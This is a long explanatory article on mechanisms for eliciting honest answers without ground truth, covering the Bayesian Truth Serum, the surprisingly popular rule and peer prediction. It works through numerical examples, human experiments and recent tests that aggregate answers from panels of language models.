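The reason is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about how common it is. They know that people with other opinions lack this evidence, so they expect the group to underestimate how common their opinion is. They can't all be right, so some honest people will get low scores. Weaver and Prelec compare this to an exam, where a wrong answer doesn't mean the student was trying to get it wrong.

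People seem to use their own choices to predict what others would do. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) cites a study that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign. Those who would wear it predicted that 61% of other students would too, while those who wouldn't predicted 30%.

### What the theorem assumes

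Prelec proved that honest answers and predictions form a strict equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, anyone who is dishonest expects a lower score. As *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates it, the theorem requires a very large group, so that no single answer noticeably changes the shares. Respondents must have a common prior that treats them all alike, and their signals must be independent given the true state of the world, which here is how common each opinion is. People with different opinions must also make different predictions.

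Real respondents don't satisfy all of these conditions. With a common prior, everyone who gives the same answer should make the same prediction, but Weaver and Prelec note that the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably. The theorem also assumes that respondents care only about their score. A manager who could go to prison for admitting a bribe would need a very large payment to make honesty worthwhile.

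Even when the conditions hold, the reward for honesty can be small. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the serum to language models, lists two cases from Prelec's paper. In the first, people already know how common each opinion is. If every taxpayer had read that 40% exaggerate, they would all predict 40%, neither answer would be surprisingly common, and liars would score as well as honest respondents. In the second, people give the same answer for different reasons, so the answer is a weaker guide to what they expect of others.

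*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that there are also dishonest equilibria with payoffs at least as high as those of the honest one.

### Small groups

With only a few respondents, the original score can reward lying. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which three people report either a "high" or a "low" opinion. A person whose opinion is "high" expects a score of −0.45 for reporting "high" and +0.30 for reporting "low", even if the other two are honest.

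This happens because the formula estimates how common "low" is from one other person's answer. If that person says "high", the formula sets the share of "low" at one-third to avoid a share of zero. In this example, a person who says "high" predicts that only 24% will say "low", so "low" looks surprisingly common even though nobody else has said it.

Witkowski and Parkes's version works with three or more respondents. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each give an opinion and predict what proportion of people will say "high". To score Ann's opinion, the asker starts with Ben's prediction and moves it up if Ann said "high" or down if she said "low". The move equals the distance from Ben's prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. The asker treats the result, y, as Ann's forecast of the probability that Cara will say "high", and gives Ann a score of 2y − y² if Cara does and 1 − y² if she doesn't. Ann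 gets a second score from applying the same rule to her own prediction.

If Ben predicts 33.9%, for example, Ann's forecast becomes 67.8% if she says "high" and 0% if she says "low". If Cara then says "high", Ann receives 0.90 for having said "high" and 0 for having said "low". Averaged over what Ben and Cara might say, Ann earns 0.79 for an honest "high" and 0.66 for a false "low".

Ann earns more on average by reporting honestly because her opinion is information Ben didn't have. If her opinion is "high", her own forecast would be above Ben's, so moving his prediction up brings it closer to what she believes than moving it down by the same amount. The payment rule, called the quadratic scoring rule, pays more on average the closer a forecast is to the forecaster's belief.

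The asker doesn't need to know the respondents' common prior, and payments are never negative. The method only handles questions with two possible answers, but *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) lists later methods that allow more.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec also showed that when everyone is honest, the highest scorers are those who gave the highest probability to the actual distribution of opinions. On a factual question, they may also be the people who know the most. This suggests using answers and predictions to find the truth as well as to pay respondents. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes using them only to find the truth, by choosing the surprisingly popular answer, which is the one whose share of the votes most exceeds its predicted share.

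The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know only that Philadelphia is large and historic, and assume it is the capital. Suppose 60% of people say "yes", but 90% would if Philadelphia were the capital. Respondents know both figures but not which one applies. Before considering their own signal, they all think the odds are 4 to 3 that Philadelphia is the capital.

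By Bayes' rule, people whose signal favours "yes" give Philadelphia a two-thirds chance of being the capital, and those whose signal favours "no" give it a one-quarter chance. Their predictions of the "yes" vote are

"yes" voters: 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 60% = 80%

"no" voters: 1/4 × 90% + 3/4 × 60% = 67.5%

The average predicted share for "yes" is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 67.5% = 75%. "Yes" wins the vote, but with only 60%. "No" gets 40% against a predicted 25%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

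Prelec and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no question with enough ideal respondents, the rule always selects the answer that the available evidence best supports. The correct answer gets more votes than it would if it were wrong. In this case, "no" gets 40% instead of 10%. Respondents who are unsure whether "no" is correct predict a figure between the two, so on average they underestimate the votes for the correct answer.

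Votes and confidence ratings alone can't provide this guarantee. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which ideal respondents vote in the same proportions and with the same confidence, even though the correct answers differ. Only the respondents' predictions of how others will vote distinguish the two questions. Among real respondents, those who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right.

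### When the rule fails

The rule works in the Philadelphia example because some people know the right answer and realise that most others don't. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explains that people who know more can often predict what people who know less will think.

Suppose instead that nobody in the group has heard of Harrisburg. Again 60% say "yes", because Philadelphia is a big city. The other 40% say "no", because they have a vague idea that state capitals tend to be smaller places. Voters on each side expect most people to reason as they do, so the "yes" voters predict that 70% will say "yes" and the "no" voters predict 30%. The average prediction is 54%, below the actual 60%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects the wrong answer.

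| Case | Said "yes" | Predicted "yes" | Rule selects | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, worked example | 60% | 75% | No | No |
| Philadelphia, nobody informed | 60% | 54% | Yes | No |
| Philadelphia, real respondents | 67% | 77% | No | No |
| Columbia, South Carolina, real respondents | 64% | 59% | Yes | Yes |

The real figures come from Prelec's 2019 talk. In the Columbia question, the majority is right and the rule keeps its answer, so the rule doesn't simply favour minorities. The proof assumes that people would vote differently if Philadelphia really were the capital. It doesn't cover the uninformed group, whose members have no evidence about the capital and would vote the same way in either case.

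The rule can also pick a wrong answer when a mistaken minority is larger than people expect. Suppose 5% of respondents think the moon landings were faked. They predict that 10% will say so, and everyone else predicts 3%. The average prediction is 3.35%, below the actual 5%, so "faked" is surprisingly popular.

Respondents could cause this kind of error deliberately by predicting very few votes for the answer they want to win. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents according to their Bayesian Truth Serum scores, which penalise inaccurate predictions.

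### How well the rule works with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Students judged whether each state's largest city was its capital, online workers answered trivia questions, and dermatologists decided whether skin lesions were malignant. Art professionals and students estimated the prices of modern artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which respondents rated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

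The gains varied with the subject. The rule made 48% fewer errors than the majority on state capitals, but these questions suit it unusually well, because informed people can foresee that others will wrongly guess the largest city. It made only 14% fewer errors on trivia. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia questions, which left little room for the rule to overturn the majority. Scientific American reports that the improvement for dermatologists was not statistically significant, probably because they were all experts and knew much the same things.

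The artworks show how the rule can correct a bias that everyone shares. Respondents knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. For a $100,000 work, an average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Voting made the bias worse because it counted the same background knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about 25% of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

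Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extended the rule to ranking four items. There are 24 possible orders, too many for people to predict a percentage for each, so the researchers asked for simpler predictions, such as which item most people would put first. In an experiment with 720 people, the resulting rankings were still more accurate than those from ordinary voting methods.

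### Whether payment makes people honest

Testing whether the serum makes people honest is harder, because the researcher needs to know when they are lying. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. They told one group that the scoring rewarded honesty and that the third of participants with the highest scores would receive $25. In the control group, a random third received $25. The serum group claimed to recognise 14% of the invented items, compared with 20% in the control group. When the researchers also offered 10 cents for every item people said they recognised, the figures were 14% with the serum and 42% without it. The serum group recognised about as many real items as the control group that was not paid per item, so they had not simply become more cautious.

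The scoring formula did not use any information about which items were invented, but it still penalised people in the serum group for claiming to know them. This penalty depends on other people answering honestly. Among people paid only to exaggerate, claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average, compared with +0.08 for denying it.

In a second experiment, participants saw after each item what their answer had earned. The serum reduced false recognition from 24% to 13%, or from 55% to 16% when participants also earned 25 cents for each item they said they recognised. It did little to reduce sincere mistakes. Even with the serum, 54% of people said they recognised the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because they confused it with "interjection".

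Results on sensitive opinions have been less encouraging. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. They expected the serum to make people admit to more undesirable views, but average agreement, on a scale from 10 to 50, was lower with the serum (23.1) than in the control group (25.0). Paying some of the bonuses halfway through, to build trust, made no clear difference.

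The serum may have made people more guarded, because they knew the researchers would examine their answers. It could also have made them think harder and reject prejudices they would otherwise have endorsed. The study had no equivalent of the invented items, so it can't show which group was more honest. Another recent test, Schoenegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, failed to replicate an earlier finding that the serum changed how people answered questions with graded scales. But Neville and Williams also describe large experiments that supported the method, using coin flips and dice rolls, where researchers know how often each result should occur.

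### Telling people that honesty pays

Few respondents could work out why the formula rewards honesty, and researchers don't usually explain it. Neville and Williams told participants that work by MIT researchers had produced "an algorithm for detecting truth-telling", which is misleading because the serum can't be used to determine whether a particular answer is true. In a talk, Prelec calls a similar approach the "intimidation" method and quotes a survey in which respondents were told that truthful answers would increase a donation made on their behalf, and that they didn't need to understand the formula.

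Critics can therefore argue that any improvement comes from the assurance and not from the incentives. If people become more honest because they believe a machine can catch them lying, a false claim and a random payment might work just as well. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that their first experiment can't rule this out. To address this, they paid 27 people according to the serum without explaining the payments or asking for honesty. These participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they were learning from the payments. But after every item they saw what their answer had earned, which most surveys don't show.

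Explaining the incentives more fully might not help. *Belief Elicitation* tested a different scoring rule that also rewards honest probability reports. The researchers asked people to report a probability they had already been given. When the researchers explained the incentives in full, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives.

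## Tests of these rules with language models as respondents

An asker can use Bayesian Truth Serum scores to choose among language models' answers even when the models earn nothing for them, as the surprisingly popular rule does with people's answers. That rule needs some respondents who know the truth and expect others to get it wrong. In most tests so far, panels of language models have had few such respondents, and the rule has done no better than a simple vote.

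### One model and its usual answers

The earliest of these tests had no panel. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, compared the probability a model gives to an answer after the question with the probability it gives to the same words after a bare question mark. The score of an answer is

P(answer | question) / P(answer | "?")

An answer's score is its probability after the question divided by its probability after a bare question mark. The second probability corresponds to the predicted share in the Bayesian Truth Serum. Suppose someone asks which Dutch city houses the government, and the model gives Amsterdam a probability of 30% and The Hague 20%. Amsterdam is also a likely answer to many other questions, so its probability after a bare question mark might be 3%, compared with 0.1% for The Hague. Amsterdam then scores 10, and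 The Hague, the correct answer, scores 200.

Goel tried this on seven GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. For each question, the method had to choose one answer from a list of true and false ones. For the smallest LLaMA-2 model, the most probable answer was true 34% of the time and the surprisingly likely answer 58%. This gain of 24 percentage points was the largest, and the other models gained between 9 and 21.

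Much of the gain for LLaMA-2 is explained by answer length. Every extra word lowers an answer's probability, so choosing the most probable answer favours short ones. When Goel corrected for length, the LLaMA-2 models chose a true answer 51% to 55% of the time, and the surprisingly likely criterion beat that by only 4 to 7 points. The correction made little difference for GPT-2, where the criterion still led by 11 to 16 points.

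TruthfulQA also favors the method, because any rule that avoids common answers will do well on questions written to attract a common mistake. Goel noticed that the method could appear to do even better when it weighted rarity so heavily that the question hardly mattered. To check for this, Goel used two tests of everyday reasoning without such traps, and accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points on one and changed little on the other. The method did badly when the correct answer was bland. On TruthfulQA's misinformation questions, where the listed correct answer is often "I have no comment", the smallest LLaMA-2 model's accuracy fell from 75% to 8%.

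### Polling five models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested the surprisingly popular rule itself. They put yes-or-no questions to five open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, drawing 25 answers from each model at each of two temperatures. They asked in separate prompts what percentage of language models would answer "yes" and how confident the model was in its own answer. They combined the answers in five ways: majority vote, taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, weighting votes by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule.

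None of the five consistently beat a single answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the higher temperature for two of the four question sets. Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard expert questions, and BoolQ contains ordinary factual ones.

| Model | Exam: single answer | Exam: majority | Exam: surprisingly popular | BoolQ: single answer | BoolQ: majority | BoolQ: surprisingly popular |
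|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 | 25.1 | 22.8 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 |

The samples were small, with 35 exam questions and 100 from BoolQ, so the study could have missed a real advantage of a few points for the rule. A third set of questions covered events after the models' training data ended. The surprisingly popular rule was right 48% to 52% of the time on these, no better than chance, though combining answers should have helped there if it could draw out hidden expertise.

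In the fourth set, Com2Sense, models judge whether a short scenario makes sense. For three of the four models tested on it, the majority vote scored 23 to 24 points below a single answer. This drop may be partly due to how the researchers processed the answers, so it may not be strong evidence that voting amplifies mistakes. A majority vote can score that far below a single answer only if many of the votes are close. Close votes should often change when a model answers again, but on Com2Sense a change of temperature altered the most common answer in only 1.5% of cases.

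As a diagnostic only, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer on the exam questions, and this was right 80% of the time. The exam's compilers had screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer, so the models' usual answer to a yes-or-no question tended to be wrong. Reversing each model's ordinary majority vote would have scored between 71% and 91%, so the 80% isn't evidence that surprise in particular is useful. On BoolQ, reversing the answers would have turned a mostly right rule into a mostly wrong one, so an asker would need to know beforehand which kind of question the models were facing.

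### Predicting the vote and knowing the answer

The models predicted votes better than they judged the truth. Across the question sets, their predictions of how many models would say "yes" followed the actual votes closely, while their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. A model that wrongly believes a popular myth can still correctly expect other models to repeat it. Its own answer is good evidence of how models that learned from similar text will answer, even where the text is wrong.

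This skill doesn't help the surprisingly popular rule, which relies on the predictions being wrong in an informative way. If every respondent in the Philadelphia example had correctly predicted the 60% "yes" vote, no answer would have been surprisingly popular. When predictions are close to accurate, the small gaps between predicted and actual votes may be mostly noise.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement to decide which questions need checking. A later version of the paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, likewise recommends treating agreement as a possible warning sign, then searching for evidence or asking a human. But models also agree on easy questions that they all get right, so agreement would trigger warnings constantly unless the asker had some other reason to think a question was misleading.

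### How alike the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models improve. The models Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested are well behind today's best, so their scores are out of date, but there is little reason to expect stronger models to make more independent mistakes.

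*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A second or third model therefore adds much less to a panel than a second or third person would.

A large panel can look better informed than it is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. If a question has four options, 15 respondents guessing at random will include a correct answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure doesn't show that the panel nearly always contained an expert. The asker still needs a way to tell a respondent who knows the answer from a lucky guesser.

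Shared wrong answers also don't prove that respondents have anything in common except the question. People who have never met may all name Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania because it is a sensible mistake. To separate the models' habits from the effect of particular questions, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave the models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. A random string has no correct answer and no common misconception that could lead the models to the same choice.

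For several pairs of models, the choices still matched more often than expected by chance. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that come only from both models favouring the same letter overall. If two models each choose B 70% of the time and the other three letters 10% each, they will agree on 52% of the strings even if they choose independently, and kappa will be 0. If they agreed on 64%, kappa would be 0.25. When kappa is above chance level, something in the particular strings must be leading both models to the same letter. For example, both might tend to copy an option letter that appears in the string.

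The experiment rules out shared knowledge and shared myths as the only reasons models agree. It also shows that models can give matching answers without planning to, which matters for the later question of collusion. It doesn't measure how much of the agreement on real questions comes from such habits, and their influence could be small when a question gives the models something to reason about.

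*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning concentrated their errors on the same wrong answers. Reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more independent, and asking a model with reasoning on the same question repeatedly would make a mistake look more certain.

Agreement between different models is more useful in some subjects than in others. Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each problem, then compared picking the most common answer among them with picking the one favoured by a panel of four models from different developers, each of which had solved the problem once. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the most common answer was right 36.7% of the time and the panel's choice 56.7%. On graduate-level science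 questions, the figures were 33.3% and 35.9%, a difference that could be chance.

The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to a competition problem, probably because there are many ways to get such a problem wrong, so mistaken models seldom reach the same number. But they did all give the same wrong answer on 3% of the science questions and 14% of the questions in a broad ten-option test. Ning Liu calls this the shared-error floor. On those questions, the asker can't tell from the vote that the answer is wrong. The surprisingly popular rule doesn't help either, because no model voted for the true answer.

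### Worse answers with better confidence

Even where models disagree, asking them to predict others' answers may not improve on counting votes. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu had four language models judge 871 code-review items. Every version of the serum, and the surprisingly popular rule, was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. A smaller test on 150 general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern.

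One percentage point on 871 items is about nine items. The reported significance levels match what an exact test gives if the rules overturned the majority on only six to nine items and were wrong every time. If so, the rules would have agreed with the majority vote on nearly every item and lowered accuracy where they differed.

Every version of the serum was better calibrated than the majority vote, though. Its calibration error, which is the gap between how confident a method is and how often it is right, was 21% to 32% lower. A method can have a lower calibration error and still get more answers wrong. Suppose a majority vote is right on 80 of 100 items and assigns 95% confidence to each, so its calibration error is 15 points. Another method is right on 79 and assigns 90% confidence to each. Its error is 11 points, which is 27% lower, even though it got one more item wrong.

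Shuo Liu explains both results by shrinkage, meaning that the serum pulls extreme scores towards the middle. A panel of similar models is often unanimous and overconfident, so lower confidence is usually more accurate. But when the vote is close, the same pull can change the decision to the wrong answer. The serum's scores are therefore more useful for choosing which items to send to a human reviewer than for choosing the answer. An asker who knows the answers to some items could instead lower the majority vote's confidence to match its accuracy on those items. The serum would be worth the extra questions only if it did better than that.

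### Predictions taken from past answers

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proved a similar conclusion about the surprisingly popular rule, then changed the rule so that it beat majority voting. They estimated the models' predictions from records of how the models had answered many questions, without asking any model to predict. If GPT-4o chose the same option as Phi-4 on 90% of past questions, then whenever Phi-4 gives an answer, the method treats Phi-4 as predicting a 90% chance that GPT-4o will agree. This requires a large set of answers but no answer key.

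Ai and colleagues prove that the correct answer's average margin is never larger under the surprisingly popular rule than under majority vote, whatever the mix of strong and weak models. For a majority vote, the margin is the number of votes for the correct answer minus the number it would get if the votes were spread evenly. For the surprisingly popular rule, it is the number of votes for the correct answer minus the number predicted. The proof assumes that each model does at least as well as guessing and that the models' answers are independent once the correct answer is fixed.

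A rule with a larger average margin can still get fewer answers right, because a few large margins can raise the average. But in a simulation with four respondents who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, accuracy followed the same order as average margin. The surprisingly popular rule was right 79.9% of the time and the majority 85.1%.

Prelec and colleagues' guarantee, that the rule finds the best-supported answer, doesn't contradict this. It applies to very large groups of ideal respondents, while here a few models of unequal ability each make up a large part of the vote. Ai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two models that are always right and two that guess. Suppose both guessers choose the wrong answer, so the vote is tied at 2–2. In the records, the two reliable models always agree with each other, and every other pair agrees half the time.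 For each reliable model, the other three models' answers imply a probability of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67 that it will choose the correct answer. For each guesser, the probability is 0.5. The correct answer's predicted vote is therefore

0.67 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.33

It received only 2 votes, so the rule rejects it. The rule in effect discounts the reliable models' agreement because that agreement was expected.

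Ai and colleagues propose an alternative called inverse surprising popularity, which uses the predictions each model would have implied if it had given the other answer. The reliable models' probabilities fall to (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33, the predicted vote falls to 1.67, and the correct answer wins. Both the ordinary and inverse rules choose the correct answer for the three other ways the two guessers could have answered. Despite its name, the inverse rule is very different from the reversed rule that scored 80% on Humanity's Last Exam.

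In the simulation with two options, the inverse rule was right 90.5% of the time. The gains on real data were smaller. With four strong models from different developers, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.3% at choosing the better of two AI replies, from 89.3% to 90.0% on the MMLU exam questions, and from 85.2% to 85.8% at predicting which mothers would drop out of a telephone health programme. The best single model scored 91.0% on MMLU, higher than the inverse rule, but the asker would need correct answers to identify that model.

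Ai and colleagues improved accuracy further by adding a second step. They treated the inverse rule's answers as a provisional answer key, used it to estimate each model's accuracy, and gave more weight to the models that scored higher. On a hard subset of MMLU, where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, the majority vote was right on 17.2% of questions, the inverse rule alone on 18.7%, and the weighted vote on 24.8%.

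Whether the inverse rule works depends on why models agree. If their errors are independent, the models that agree most often are the accurate ones, and their agreement deserves extra weight. The rule can fail when some models are near-copies. Suppose two of the four are near-copies that always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time, while the other two are independent and each right 80% of the time. When the copies choose one option and the independent pair chooses the other, the independent pair is right 91% of the time. The inverse rule chooses the copies' answer because it gives extra weight to their constant agreement. The ordinary surprisingly popular rule would have chosen correctly in this case.

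Ai and colleagues also tested a panel that included two models from each of four families, which made some shared errors likely. The inverse rule still beat the majority on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 1.0 points, so any shared errors did not cancel its benefit there. A panel made up mostly of one developer's models would be a harder test.

### The missing minority

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues and Shuo Liu attribute the surprisingly popular rule's failures to what the models have in common, while Ai and colleagues argue that strong models have fewer of the systematic biases that the rule corrects in people. Shared errors alone would not defeat the rule, since it corrects the common mistake about Philadelphia. The panels of models also seem to lack an informed minority that foresees the others' error.

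Drawing 25 answers from one model doesn't produce respondents who expect to be in the minority. If 20 answers say "yes" and 5 say "no", all 25 come from the same network with the same information and differ only by chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked for the predictions in separate prompts, so a "no" was not tied to any expectation about who would disagree. Ai and colleagues' records can't represent that expectation either. Their models agree with one another at least as often as chance, so the method always treats a model's answer as a prediction that others are more likely to share it than if they were guessing. It can't record that a model answered "no" while expecting nearly everyone else to say "yes".

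A better panel would include some models with evidence that the others don't have, and those models would need to know this. Suppose an asker wants to know whether a company still has the same chief executive. Seven of ten models rely on old training data and say "yes", and they predict that 95% of models will agree. The other three have found yesterday's announcement of a resignation. They say "no", but expect 75% of models to say "yes" because most won't have seen the news. The average prediction for "yes" is

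0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 75% = 89%

Only 70% say "yes", so "no" is surprisingly popular, and the rule correctly chooses it. If the three informed models instead predict that 10% will say "yes", as if every respondent had seen the announcement, the average prediction is 69.5%. "Yes" is then slightly more common than predicted, so the rule chooses the wrong answer even though three models gave the right one.

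It is uncertain whether models could supply this foresight. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models were poor at forecasting other named models' exam results. A model might more easily foresee that another model lacks a particular document than predict which exam subjects it does badly in, especially if the prompt states what the others have seen. But an asker who knows which models have the document can simply believe those models. The surprisingly popular rule would be most useful when the asker doesn't know the models' sources and tools, but the models can predict to some extent what the others are missing.

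## Scoring a report by how well it predicts another report

Peer prediction asks respondents only for their own answers and uses those to predict what others will answer, whereas the Bayesian Truth Serum asks respondents to make the predictions themselves. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser devised the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005) for ratings of things like restaurants and research proposals. Raters may want to be nice or may fear retaliation, and nobody can check their opinions against the facts.

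### The 2005 mechanism

Suppose Alice and Bob review a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each tries it separately and gets the right impression 80% of the time. As in the earlier example with models A and B, each reviewer has a 68% chance of sharing the other's impression.

Alice reports "good" or "bad", and the mechanism converts her report into a forecast that gives Bob a 68% chance of saying the same. Once Bob has reported, the logarithmic rule pays her ln 0.68 = −0.386 if their reports match and ln 0.32 = −1.139 if they don't. If Bob is honest, Alice expects −0.627 for telling the truth, as model A did. For a lie, she expects

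0.32 × (−0.386) + 0.68 × (−1.139) = −0.898

Lying changes the forecast made on Alice's behalf without changing what Bob is likely to say, so it is an equilibrium for both to be honest. Miller and colleagues prove this for any strictly proper scoring rule and any number of possible signals, provided that different signals imply different forecasts of the peer's report. The method works without anyone finding out whether the product is good. The proof doesn't cover what happens if Bob lies too.

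Honest reports get higher scores only on average. Alice has a 32% chance of getting the lower score for an honest report, and she might then wrongly conclude that honesty was a mistake. Miller and colleagues expect few raters to check the mathematics, and suggest that outside experts or auditors vouch for the system.

### Setting the payments

Besides adding a constant, the asker can multiply all the scores by a positive number without making lies more attractive. A large enough multiplier can make it worthwhile for Alice to try the product. If she reports without trying it, she matches Bob half the time and scores −0.763 on average, 0.136 less than for an honest review. If trying the product costs her the equivalent of $1, each point must be worth more than about $7.40 to make trying it worthwhile.

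Larger payments can also outweigh a conflict of interest. Suppose Alice didn't like the product but is friends with the seller, and posting a good review is worth $10 to her. Lying lowers her score by 0.271 points, so each point must be worth at least $37. If the asker adds a constant so that nobody loses money, a reviewer receives about $28 for a match and nothing for a mismatch. The asker then pays about $19 on average for an honest review. With three or more reviewers, the asker can recover this money by charging each of them the amount paid to another reviewer whose score they can't affect, although some reviewers would then lose money.

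When reviews appear one at a time, the last reviewer has no later report to be scored against, and so has no incentive to be honest. This makes the last report a poor test of the one before it, and the problem can spread back through the whole series. Miller and colleagues suggest withholding the last three reports until all three are in, then scoring those reviewers against one another.

### Why paying for agreement fails

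In the example with Alice and Bob, "good" and "bad" are equally common, so the score amounts to a simple payment for agreement. Such a payment fails when one answer is much more common than the other, because people with an unusual opinion do better by hiding it. Paying for the most popular answer fails for the same reason.

Miller and colleagues give an example in which a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product makes a good impression on 85% of reviewers and a low-quality one on 45%, so 65% of impressions are good. A reviewer with a bad impression lowers their estimate of the product's quality, but still sees a 54% chance that the next reviewer's impression will be good. If reviewers earned $1 for matching the next reviewer's report, this reviewer would expect 54 cents for falsely reporting a good impression and 46 cents for telling the truth.

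Peer prediction takes into account that good impressions are more common. After a "good" report, it forecasts a 71% chance that the next report will be "good", and after a "bad" report it forecasts 54%. The logarithmic scores are:

| Report | Peer says "good" | Peer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Bad" | −0.62 | −0.78 |

The reviewer with the bad impression now expects −0.69 for telling the truth and −0.75 for lying. A "bad" report scores higher when the peer reports "good" than when the peer agrees, because the peer is still more likely to report "good". A "good" report can score higher than a "bad" one, but it makes a more confident forecast, so it scores lower if the peer reports "bad".

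### What the designer must know

To make these forecasts, the designer has to know how likely each type of product is and how often each type produces each impression. The reviewers must also accept these figures, which is the assumption of a common prior.

Suppose Alice knows that 90% of this seller's products are good, while the mechanism still uses 50%. After a bad impression, she still sees a 69% chance that the product is good and a 62% chance that Bob will say so. The mechanism puts the chance of a "good" report from Bob at 32% if she tells the truth and 68% if she lies. The second forecast is closer to her own, so she expects a score of −0.85 for the truth and −0.68 for the lie. If the mechanism also used 90%, its forecast would be 62% after a "bad" report from her and 78% after a "good" one. She would then expect −0.67 for the truth and −0.74 for the lie.

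Miller and colleagues propose estimating the prior from past ratings and letting reviewers report their own beliefs if they differ from it, preferably before they see the product. This does not help if a reviewer has a separate clue about what the peer will say. For example, an economist on an interdisciplinary panel may be able to guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the mechanism asks only for the economist's own opinion, they may shift it towards what the computer scientists are likely to say. The panel could instead ask for a separate judgement from the point of view of each discipline.

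Later methods require the designer to know less. The Bayesian Truth Serum asks the respondents for the forecasts. Other methods ask many similar questions and estimate from the answers how reports are related. With enough yes-or-no questions, the method in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) needs only one fact about the prior, whether "yes" is the true answer more than half the time. Without that fact, the method could not distinguish honest forecasts from forecasts that were all reversed.

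### The score as mutual information

Before Alice reports, the best forecast of Bob's answer is 50%, which earns ln 0.5 = −0.693. Her honest report improves the forecast and raises its average score to −0.627. The gain is

−0.627 − (−0.693) = 0.066

This is the mutual information between their impressions, a measure of how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Mutual information is zero if the two are unrelated, and would be 0.693 if Alice's impression always revealed Bob's. Her honest report therefore removes slightly less than a tenth of the uncertainty about his. In general, the mutual information between X and Y is

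I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

where the sum covers every possible pair of values. The fraction compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were unrelated. Alice and Bob both have a good impression 34% of the time, for example, compared with 25% if their impressions were unrelated.

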